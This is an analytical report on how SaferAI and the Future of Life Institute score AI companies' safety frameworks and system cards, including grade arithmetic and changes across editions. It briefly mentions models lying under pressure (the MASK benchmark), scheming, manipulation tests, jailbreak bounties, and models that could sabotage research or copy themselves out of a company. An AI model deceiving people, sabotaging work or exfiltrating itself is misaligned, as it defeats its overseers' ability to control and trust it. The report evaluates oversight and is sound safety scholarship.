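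xAI's own framework has a good example of a number that is precise and undemanding. The company tests honesty with MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. In the August 2025 version, xAI's condition for releasing a model is a dishonesty rate below one in two. Anyone can check whether a model meets this, which is a real advantage over "acceptable risk," but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Stelling and colleagues praised the clarity of xAI's thresholds, complained that it had not explained why they indicated danger, and gave it only 10% for quantitative thresholds.

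Stelling and colleagues also scored xAI much lower on risk tolerance than SaferAI had in July, giving it 13% instead of 57%. In its August framework, xAI focuses on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% for describing a tolerance and zero on the two criteria that require probabilities, because "non-trivial" is not a probability. They also objected that xAI had set no tolerance for losing control of a model.

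It is hard to tell how much of that drop came from changes in xAI's document. Stelling and colleagues list several scores that fell because xAI softened its commitments between February and August 2025, but risk tolerance is not among them. The standard also became stricter. In July the first criterion required a tolerance covering most risks, while in the later study it required one covering all risks. In their summary of xAI, they still describe its willingness to set a quantitative tolerance as best in class, although Meta now leads this branch with 22%.

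Companies deserve some credit for stating numbers, because outsiders can then dispute them. Three overlapping criteria may give too much credit, since a company that omits probabilities loses points twice. The later scores are closer to what xAI had done, which was to state how severe an outcome it had in mind but not what probability it would accept.

### The results, and why two companies fell

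In the first edition, SaferAI scored companies from 0 to 5 on risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. Every company scored far below 4, the threshold for what SaferAI calls strong risk management. Google DeepMind's score was twice Meta's. SaferAI initially left out governance because good governance should already improve a company's other scores, so scoring it separately might count it twice. By 2025, SaferAI had added governance and switched to percentages.

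| Company | July 2025 | Revised study, March 2026 | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

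(The last four columns are from the revised study.)

Among the other seven companies in the study, the Emirati firm G42 came third overall with 24%, though SaferAI had helped it write its framework. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The study covers only companies that kept a promise, made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to publish a framework. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, made the same promise but published nothing. They were not scored, so Cohere appears last even though it kept its promise.

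Anthropic and DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI took second place from DeepMind. Part of the explanation is that the two companies had weakened their policies. SaferAI scored the first version of Anthropic's framework in 2024 and version 2.2 the next year. In between, Anthropic had removed a numerical safety buffer and some of its planning for a pause. It had also relaxed its security standard against insiders who might steal a model, one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which required that standard. DeepMind had made its safeguards depend on the rest of the industry adopting similar ones, dropped a target date for putting its framework into practice, and replaced a fixed schedule of evaluations with "regular" ones. (SaferAI lists DeepMind's changes by comparing its first framework with the one in force in late 2025, so some of them may have come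 after July.)

SaferAI had also changed its method, which probably hurt DeepMind in particular. DeepMind's research and system cards no longer counted, and Campos said that Google scored comparatively low, despite some good safety research, because it made few solid commitments. The new governance dimension also hurt DeepMind, which scored only 16% on it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025). Anthropic scored 48% on governance, so the new dimension should have helped it, and its fall is therefore better evidence of a weaker policy than DeepMind's. For both companies, the list of deleted commitments is more informative than the drop in the total score. Meta's score rose because it published its framework in February 2025, after the first edition.

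Total scores barely changed between July 2025 and the later study, but some component scores changed a lot. xAI's score for risk identification rose from 5% in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) to 22% in the study, mainly because its new framework lists five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should refuse to help. Stelling and colleagues consider this list the best published example of its kind. The gain offset much of what xAI lost on risk tolerance. DeepMind gained points for covering harmful manipulation but lost points on governance after it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function."

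Differences of a point or two mean very little here, because the study's main table and appendix disagree on some scores. OpenAI's governance score is 35% in one and 39% in the other, and the highest risk analysis score is OpenAI's 28% in the table but Meta's 30% in the appendix. Using the higher figure for OpenAI in each dimension gives it an average of 34.25%, the same as Anthropic's. Meta's one-point lead over DeepMind is equally uncertain, and other scorecards rank DeepMind above Meta.

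The gaps between the leading pair and the rest, and between all twelve companies and SaferAI's ideal, are large enough to remain despite this. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51%, while the median company scored 18%. This hypothetical company would score 75% on governance, because companies have between them already promised most of what SaferAI wants, such as a board committee on risk or outside audits, but only 28% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance practices exist and companies have not adopted them, whereas a sound way of setting and measuring a risk tolerance for AI may not exist yet. If they are right, a low score for governance is a fairer criticism of a company than a low score for risk analysis.

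### A rubric with letter grades

In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a different way to judge the same documents in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Their rubric has seven broad criteria, each graded from A to F, but they did not use it to grade any companies. Stelling and colleagues borrowed some of the rubric paper's reasons for rating frameworks publicly, including the hope that companies would care about their reputations and that detailed criticism would show them what to fix.

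SaferAI objects that a term in the rubric like "robustness" describes a desirable quality but not how to achieve it. A company with a C for robustness would have to work out what was missing, whereas one with 0% for evaluation frequency knows to commit to a schedule. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that does well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too, but nobody has tested this by grading the same frameworks both ways.

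A framework could earn points on SaferAI's list for having thresholds, a committee and an audit, even if the thresholds are too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A grader using a broad criterion could mark it down for that, though two graders could easily disagree about what deserves a B. SaferAI's scorers had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They admit that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp, and they revised scores until few disagreements remained.

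### Policy text and conduct

A company's written policies can differ from its behavior, since it can ignore a good policy or behave well with little in writing. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that DeepMind made a version of this complaint about the July 2025 ratings, saying that SaferAI had not taken all of its safety efforts into account.

Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies with good private practices and overrate companies that break their promises. They cannot tell the two apart without independent audits. They respond that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. A low-scoring framework probably describes inadequate risk management, whatever else the company may be doing. They recognize that detailed commitments can create legal liability, but they regard that liability as part of a framework's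 purpose. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

This is a convincing reply to DeepMind, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a practice it never promised to continue. It helps less with companies that promise too much. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that either the leading developers have something to learn from the others, or companies with weaker models find ambitious promises easy to make because they are under less pressure to carry them out. The fines may not help much either, because they give companies a reason to weaken their promises, such as by writing "may" instead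 of "will", as well as a reason to keep them.

The scorers saw only descriptions of the processes companies promised, so the scores do not measure whether those processes are any good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could get full credit for hiring outside auditors even if the auditors lacked the expertise or independence to find anything. The wording of their scale obscures this limitation, because a score of 90% is supposed to mean that "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature."

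Companies can also rewrite their promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed from the start to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. SaferAI gave version 2.2 of the policy 50% on this criterion, and no company scored higher. In version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The criterion makes up 3.25% of the total score, so losing all credit for it would lower Anthropic's total by 1.6 points and put OpenAI first if nothing else changed.

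In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky defended the new version of Anthropic's policy in a personal capacity. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Stelling and colleagues cite him for the view that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. They credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which they say xAI and DeepMind had not done when they weakened their own commitments. Their scale still favors firm commitments, so a company that deliberately chooses flexibility will lose points.

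A policy's wording is also a poorer guide to what the company will do if the policy is meant to be flexible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, would normally have read the exact text more closely, but he saw flexibility as the new version's basic design principle. He still expected the policy to influence Anthropic's choices somewhat. SaferAI's assessment period closed before version 3.0 came out, so the 34% in the revised study is a score for version 2.2, not for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

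## How the AI Safety Index turns system cards into grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. It asks experts to grade what companies promise in their safety frameworks, which is all that SaferAI scores, and also what they report having done. Much of the evidence for what they have done comes from system cards. In the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

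### Six domains and a survey

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers judge | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | System cards, company survey |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmark scores, privacy, watermarking, incidents, military use | Outside benchmarks, company policies, news reports |
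| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company plans to identify, measure, reduce and govern risks | Published frameworks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability | Research papers, company statements, survey |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection of whistleblowers | Company policies, survey, news reports |
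| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, positions on AI laws | Company documents, public statements |

Thirty-five of the indicators come from the previous edition, and the two new ones, on safety incidents and military use, are both in Current Harms. For Safety Frameworks, the institute uses SaferAI's four-part structure and some of its evidence, but the institute's own reviewers do the scoring.

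The staff stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026 and sent it to the reviewers the same day, so Anthropic's grade depends on the card for Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the later card for Mythos 5.1. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic judged the model less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. A company's grade can combine evidence about different models. For xAI, the staff used test reports from the Grok 4.1 card and benchmark scores for Grok 4.3.

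System cards leave out much of what the institute wants to know, so on April 20 it emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions. Almost half of the questions were about whistleblowing, and six were about outside testing before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

The staff then put everything into grading sheets, tables of evidence with a column for each company. For each indicator, the reviewers see a definition, a reason for including it, the relevant laws and a summary of each company's disclosures, usually with links to the original documents. These summaries probably influence the grades heavily, because few reviewers assessing nine companies will read every card in full.

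### Where system cards count most

In Risk Assessment, the institute judges how well a company tested its current flagship model. It counts tests the company has carried out, not promises to test. Three of the six indicators cover the company's own dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, and human uplift trials. The other three cover work by outsiders: independent review of the company's tests, external testing before release, and bug bounties.

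The Future of Life Institute divides the evidence on dangerous capability evaluations into five areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation of people. Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests in all five. The staff found no tests on manipulation from OpenAI or Meta, and none on AI research from xAI. Two reviewers still thought OpenAI had the broadest coverage, and the institute credits OpenAI's lead in this domain partly to a "broader evaluation suite." The reviewers may have been counting tests instead of areas, since the biology section of the sheet has more entries for OpenAI than for any other company.

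The institute judges elicitation by how clearly a company explains its methods. OpenAI reported whether GPT-5.5 could solve hacking challenges within 12 attempts, and Meta allowed up to 30 attempts on a similar set. The staff found only that xAI had tested versions of its model without safeguards. A company can do well on this indicator by describing its methods fully, even if better methods exist, so a reviewer who cares about the quality of the methods has to judge that separately.

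Independent review means outside experts check whether a company ran its own tests properly and interpreted them correctly. The staff found no such review at any of the nine companies, so the indicator doesn't distinguish between them, though it can lower all their grades. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the developer met its legal duties concerning its safety framework, which is a narrower task than judging the quality of its tests.

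Much of the evidence on external testing comes from the survey. OpenAI, which answered in detail, gave testers two to three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5.5, including versions without the usual refusals. It offers to pay testers regardless of what they find, and it has the final say over what the system card includes about their work. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and has the same final say. Anthropic named the UK's AI Security Institute as a tester but did not specify their financial relationship. xAI did not return the survey, and its card doesn't specify any external testing.

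In its summary of the domain, the institute says that only OpenAI disclosed when external testing took place relative to the model's use inside the company. OpenAI had said that the tests finished after broad internal use began. But according to the grading sheet, Meta's external tests finished before broad internal use. Leaving out Meta is a small mistake, but it concerns a risk the institute considers important, and Meta's practice was the better one.

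The last indicator covers rewards for outsiders who find ways to make a model misbehave. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. xAI's program explicitly excludes model behavior. The evidence on Meta is again inconsistent. The institute lists bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors" among Meta's achievements, but in the grading sheet it describes the program as restricted to privacy and security problems.

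### One row: biological and chemical risk

In the biology and chemistry row, for example, the staff reduced each system card for the reviewers to the company's decision about the level of risk, its rationale, the scope of its tests and its methods. This table condenses the staff's entries further.

| Model | Decision | Rationale | Scope | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Cannot confidently rule out help with known weapons, so strong safeguards apply; below the threshold for novel weapons | Good at combining published research, weak at new approaches | Expert red-teaming, virology tasks and questions, evading DNA screening, designing biological sequences | Tools and extended reasoning; several versions, including helpful-only ones; comparison with experts and other models |
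| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | "High" capability, below "Critical" | Beat baselines on some knowledge tests but stayed below preset limits on laboratory and design tests | Seven tests of knowledge, troubleshooting and design; outside tests; a bug bounty | Several pre-release versions; tools for some tasks; comparison with PhD-level experts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the alert threshold | Accurate, usable information, but not novel or complete enough at critical stages | Multiple-choice and open-ended questions, expert red-teaming, early results of a laboratory trial, outside tests | A mode with extra reasoning; questions tailored to different kinds of attacker; expert judgment |
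| Muse Spark (Meta) | "High" risk without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them | Scored too well to rule out a substantial contribution to an attack | Scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, scientific work with tools | Ordinary and helpful-only versions; no external tools on sensitive tests; comparison with similar models |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | No risk level given | Results broadly similar to Grok 4's | Biology knowledge, troubleshooting, reading papers, genetic cloning, chemistry | Human baselines; comparison with other models |

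For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the staff wrote only "Not Mentioned." According to the sheet, Z.ai released the same version of its model that it had used in its final safety evaluations, but there are no details of those evaluations, so the reviewers could not tell what Z.ai had tested for.

A reviewer can see from this row that five companies tested for biological and chemical risk, and roughly how. It is much harder to tell whether the tests support the decisions, because the staff left out the models' scores. For example, for an OpenAI test about mistakes in laboratory protocols, the sheet gives the number of protocols (52), the number of experts who set the human baseline (12) and the score of an expert at the 80th percentile (36.4%), but not GPT-5.5's score. A reviewer would have to open the cards to check whether Stein-Perlman's 2025 complaint about unexplained conclusions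 still applied. The cyberattack row is better because it includes some results, such as Opus 4.7's 96% on a set of hacking challenges.

The decisions are also hard to compare because each company applied its own threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all treated their models as needing extra safeguards in biology, while Google placed Gemini below even its early-warning level. Gemini may have been less capable, or Google may have set its threshold higher. To find out which, a reviewer would need results from the same tests on all the models and each company's exact threshold.

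Another problem with Google's cell is that much of it describes work on an earlier model. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to its Gemini 3 Pro report for details of the evaluations, so the staff used both documents. For biology and chemistry, they cite only one page of the 3.1 Pro card, compared with 19 pages of Meta's report. Reusing an earlier report is reasonable when the methods have not changed, but it makes it hard to tell what Google did for the model under review, including on uplift trials.

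### Did any company run an uplift trial?

The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model being graded. One reviewer called the omission "a big threat vector." Yet in the biology row, the institute's evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro includes early results from a "wet lab" uplift trial, in which people do physical laboratory work, not just answer questions or write plans.

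The row on uplift trials resolves most of the contradiction. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded it. The trial compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is older than the model on the sheet. The staff found no mention of an uplift trial in the 3.1 Pro card, so the entry in the biology row apparently came from the Gemini 3 Pro report. The institute's finding is therefore correct on its own evidence, but a reviewer who read only the biology row could easily have credited Google with a trial of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

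A trial of an older model can still give a company reason to worry about a new one, but it can't give much reassurance. If Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices substantially, a more capable successor probably would too. If it did not help them, that would be much weaker evidence about the successor, which might have crossed the point at which the help becomes useful.

Anthropic had run two trials for Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before the one on the sheet. In one, it examined whether a model could do the work of a creative expert biologist. In the other, PhD-level experts tried to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. For OpenAI, the staff found no mention of a randomized trial since the GPT-5 card. The staff recorded Anthropic's and Google's earlier work in those companies' cells, so reviewers could give some credit for it. The headline finding omits this history, so someone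 who read only that might think the leading companies had never tried the method.

Google ran a controlled experiment on manipulation, comparing how far Gemini 3.1 Pro and a non-AI method could change participants' beliefs. On the measure with the largest effect, the odds of a change were 3.6 times as high with Gemini, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below Google's alert threshold. The experiment does not count as an uplift trial because the participants were the targets of the manipulation, not people using the model to cause harm. It still provides evidence from human subjects about a dangerous capability of the graded model, which the institute wants more companies to produce.

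### How a reviewer chooses a letter

Six of the reviewers are academics and one runs an advocacy group. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, using letters from A to F with an optional plus or minus. The indicators have no fixed weights because the institute wanted the experts to emphasize whatever they considered most critical. One reviewer could therefore treat the lack of uplift trials as decisive while another hardly counted it.

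Reviewers graded each company against absolute standards, so all nine could in principle have received an A or an F. For Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with strong independent review. A company with robust tests but limited external review fits a B, and one with partial tests and little outside input fits a C. An F means no credible assessment. Since the staff found no independent review of any company's tests, a reviewer who followed the scale literally could not have given an A. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+.

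The scale also combines the quality of the tests with the danger that remains. An A requires "no serious harm potential," and a B requires that serious harms be well controlled. A company that runs excellent tests and discovers that its model could help someone make a weapon would meet the A standard for testing but not for harm, and the scale doesn't specify which should take priority. For example, Meta reported that Muse Spark was high-risk in biology without safeguards. A reviewer could reward Meta for finding and disclosing this, or mark it down for building a model with that potential.

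The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, and then averages the six domain scores:

S = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) ÷ 6

S is the company's overall score, and D₁ to D₆ are its average grades in the six domains. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. Raising Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade to an A would have increased its overall score by less than 0.3 points on a scale where an A is worth 4.

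Giving every domain equal weight can produce odd weights for the indicators. If every reviewer treated the indicators within a domain as equally important, the three on a company's own dangerous capability testing would make up 8.3% of the total, while the three on whistleblowing would make up 12.5% because they share their domain with only one other indicator. Reviewers can weight indicators differently within a domain, for example by giving most of the weight to company structure, but they can't make Risk Assessment count for more than Governance.

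### Why Anthropic's letters do not give its score

In its two-page summary of the Index, the Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic an overall score of 2.66. Its six letters are C+ for Risk Assessment, B- for Current Harms, B- for Safety Frameworks, D+ for Existential Safety, B for Governance and B+ for Information Sharing. On the US grade-point scale that the institute uses, these average:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

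The missing 0.11 points come from rounding. The institute evidently averages the exact domain scores but publishes them only as letters. It also seems to round down when it assigns letters, since it prints 2.66 as a C+ (2.3) even though a B- (2.7) is much closer. It doesn't state a rounding rule, but it calls the letter values "grade boundaries," which would make 2.66 a C+ if a B- requires at least 2.7.

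Rounding each domain score down to a letter is consistent with the published overall scores of all nine companies, each of which is above the average of the company's letters. Meta's grades rule out rounding to the nearest letter, because the highest domain scores that would round to its six letters average about 1.26, and its published score is 1.32.

This affects some of the institute's main findings. It reports that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. With rounding to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B-. xAI, with 0.65, and DeepSeek, with 0.47, would each have a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company with an F. Nothing about the companies' conduct would be different. (The institute is not entirely consistent about the letters either. It gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text of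 the full report.)

The letters can also hide differences within a domain. OpenAI leads Risk Assessment, according to the institute, but it has the same C+ as two other companies, so readers can't tell whether its lead is 0.01 or 0.3. Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud overall, 0.88 to 0.87, even though its published letter grades average 0.57 and Alibaba's average 0.68. A slightly different grade from one reviewer in one domain could reverse that order. The decimals are more informative than the letters, but the institute publishes them only for the overall score.

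The scale on the Future of Life Institute's web page for the Index lists letter grades without pluses or minuses. A reader who wants to redo the calculation needs the scale in the PDF.

### Disagreement among the reviewers

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages and selected comments. If three reviewers give a company an A-, a C+ and a D, the average is 2.33, or a C+, which is the same grade the company would get if all three chose a C+. Readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed that the company's work was mediocre or disagreed sharply about it. The institute also doesn't publish the number of reviewers for each domain, so a grade might depend on seven opinions or on far fewer.

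The published comments suggest that the reviewers really do disagree. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of whistleblower retaliation at those companies. In Risk Assessment, one reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and automated AI research. Another comment was that the companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and did not discuss how they chose which risks to test. A reviewer who holds that view might reasonably give low grades even to companies that ran every test on the sheet.

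The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that expert judgment is in tension with consistent grading, and that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their grades. Its written scales are meant to reduce the inconsistency and probably do, but outsiders can't check how much without the individual grades. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without revealing who gave them.

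### Trust and silence

The institute says its reliance on companies' honesty is a significant limitation, given the stakes. In some domains it has other evidence. For Current Harms, its staff use benchmark scores from outside researchers and news reports about lawsuits and accidents. Journalists have also uncovered practices that companies did not disclose.

Reviewers have much less independent evidence for the Risk Assessment domain, where the main sources are the companies' own system cards and survey answers. Even outside testers' findings often reach the reviewers in a summary that the company wrote or approved. Independent review could show whether a company had described its tests accurately, but none of the nine companies had any to report. Grades in this domain, which relies most on system cards, therefore also depend most on the assumption that companies are honest.

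When a company publishes nothing about an indicator, it may have done nothing or may have done something without disclosing it. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It says it chose indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences, and it uses the survey to fill some of the gaps. It also gives reviewers background on Chinese regulation, partly because Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments for reasons that have little to do with safety.

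These measures help only up to a point. For example, the institute wanted to assess how well companies protect their models from theft, but companies rarely disclose enough information. It says it looks instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. This is a poor substitute, since a company could test a model's hacking ability thoroughly and still leave the model easy to steal.

The survey does settle a few cases. Z.ai replied that it had not commissioned any external testing of its model before release. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which did not reply, the staff could write only that there was no public mention of any. All four companies received an F for Risk Assessment, so any credit Z.ai got for its frankness was too small to change the letter. (It may have gained something in Information Sharing, where answering the survey is one of the ten indicators.)

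An F is a fair grade for a company that releases a powerful model without showing the public any serious testing. But the scale also describes an F as "serious harm uncontrolled," and the reviewers could not know whether that was true of a company that had said nothing. The grading sheet would look the same whether DeepSeek had run no tests for biological risk or had run some and not published them.

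## How developers' grades moved across four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published the AI Safety Index four times, so its grades should show whether companies are testing and disclosing more over time, as well as how they compare with each other in a single edition. In the table, the numbers in parentheses are overall scores.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 (34 indicators) | December 2025 (35 indicators) | July 2026 (37 indicators) |
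|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
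| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

(Z.ai appeared in the first two editions as Zhipu AI. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* gives the other five letters for 2024. The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes a magazine article that puts Zhipu at D+ or lower.)

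In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the July edition as its index. The two winter editions came out on December 11, 2024 and December 2, 2025, so a fifth edition may come out soon.

Anthropic has come first in every edition, and no company has scored above a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared second place in 2024 and have been second and third since. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, a press release for the December 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) said that the top performers were widening the gap. The distance between third and fourth place had indeed grown from 0.53 to 0.91 points in five months, but by July 2026 it had shrunk to 0.69.

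Grades tend to move together. Between the first two editions, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all rose. Between the last two, only Meta's score rose among the eight returning companies. When nearly every score moves in the same direction, the grading may have changed as well as the companies.

### OpenAI's lost letter

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in the July 2026 scorecard, which marks the change with a downward arrow. Its score dropped by 0.03 points, from 2.31 to 2.28, which is just below the 2.3 required for a C+. A company's overall score falls by about that much if one of five reviewers lowers its grade in a single domain by a whole letter. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, 0.07 points, but its grade stayed at C.

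Of the two letters in the July report, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) uses the C, which fits the Future of Life Institute's earlier practice. In December 2025, the institute published a number beside every domain letter and had rounded each number down to get the letter. Google DeepMind's 2.28 for Information Sharing, for example, became a C.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's overall scores were almost unchanged, although OpenAI's letter grade fell and Anthropic's stayed the same. Both companies' scores fell much more in Risk Assessment, the domain that depends most on system cards.

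### The fall in Risk Assessment

For July 2026 the institute published only letter grades for the domains, but each letter covers a range of scores. OpenAI's C+ means a score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so its score fell by at least 0.3 points from 3.00 in December.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B (3.18) | C+ | down 0.5 to 0.9 |
| OpenAI | B (3.00) | C+ | down 0.3 to 0.7 |
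| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.68) | C+ | between no change and down 0.4 |
| Z.ai | D+ (1.50) | F | down 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Meta | D (1.18) | D+ | up 0.1 to 0.5 |
| xAI | D (1.18) | D- | down 0.2 to 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.00) | F | down 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D (1.00) | F | down 0.3 to 1.0 |

These changes are too large to come from rounding, and new indicators cannot explain them because the domain had the same six both times. Anthropic lost more than OpenAI, which took over first place in the domain.

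In July, the reviewers criticized the lack of uplift trials and independent reviews, but these gaps cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI lost their B grades. The Future of Life Institute had already reported both gaps in December, when the reviewers gave both companies a B.

Anthropic was also unlucky with timing. The December edition graded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and criticized Anthropic for not running an uplift trial in its latest round of testing. Anthropic ran two trials for Claude Opus 4.6 between that edition and the next, so neither edition graded a model that had one.

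The complaint about internal use is newer. In December the subject came up mainly in praise of Z.ai, which had arranged outside tests before its staff used the model widely. In July the reviewers noted that OpenAI's outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. If a model can sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, a test completed after that period is too late to prevent it. The institute now advises OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use begins. The late testing could explain part of OpenAI's fall, but it explains Anthropic's less well, because Anthropic had not specified when its outside tests took place.

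The institute had also changed its survey to ask companies about each outside tester's financial, governance and commercial ties to them. The reviewers then criticized OpenAI and Google DeepMind for paying testers, and other companies for saying too little about their testers' independence. Better questions probably gave the reviewers more to object to, even where a company's practice had stayed the same.

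The models may also have become more dangerous, which could lower grades because the grading scale covers harm as well as testing. The institute's introduction to the July edition emphasizes how much more capable models had become, but the published comments don't show whether any reviewer lowered a grade for this reason.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades seem to have fallen more because reviewers judged familiar gaps more strictly than because either company had cut back its testing. Z.ai's grade fell for a clearer reason. In December the reviewers commended it for outside testing and for letting testers publish their results uncensored. In July they graded a newer model, GLM-5, and Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

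### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta's improvement is the easiest to connect to the company's actions. In December the institute advised Meta to explain its testing methods, evaluate its models more rigorously, put more substance into its model cards and answer the survey. Meta then published a long safety report on Muse Spark, and the institute's staff cite pages 15 to 70 for tests on biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta also returned the survey and named outside testers, including the security company Irregular and Apollo Research, which looked for deceptive behavior.

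Meta's Risk Assessment grade rose by only one step, from D to D+. Its biggest gain was in Information Sharing, where its score rose from 0.85 to at least 1.3. Answering the survey counts toward that score, and the reviewers also noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change in leadership. These gains outweighed a fall in Current Harms, where the reviewers cited its record on children's safety. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth partly because xAI and Z.ai fell, but its July score of 1.32 would have earned fourth place in December too.

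xAI went the other way, from fourth to seventh. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, and the reviewers also criticized its elicitation. The evidence was old as well, since the card for Grok 4.1 dated from November 2025.

Much of the fall came from other domains. xAI's score for Information Sharing dropped from 2.20 to below 1.3, and its score for Governance and Accountability dropped from 1.20 to below 0.7. For the first time since the first edition, xAI had not returned the survey. Its answers in December had been the main evidence on how it handled whistleblowers, including who oversaw complaints and how it protected people from retaliation, so the reviewers now had much less to credit.

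The drop is therefore good evidence that xAI became less open, but weaker evidence that it treated whistleblowers worse, because the company could have kept the same policy and stopped describing it.

### Unexplained moves

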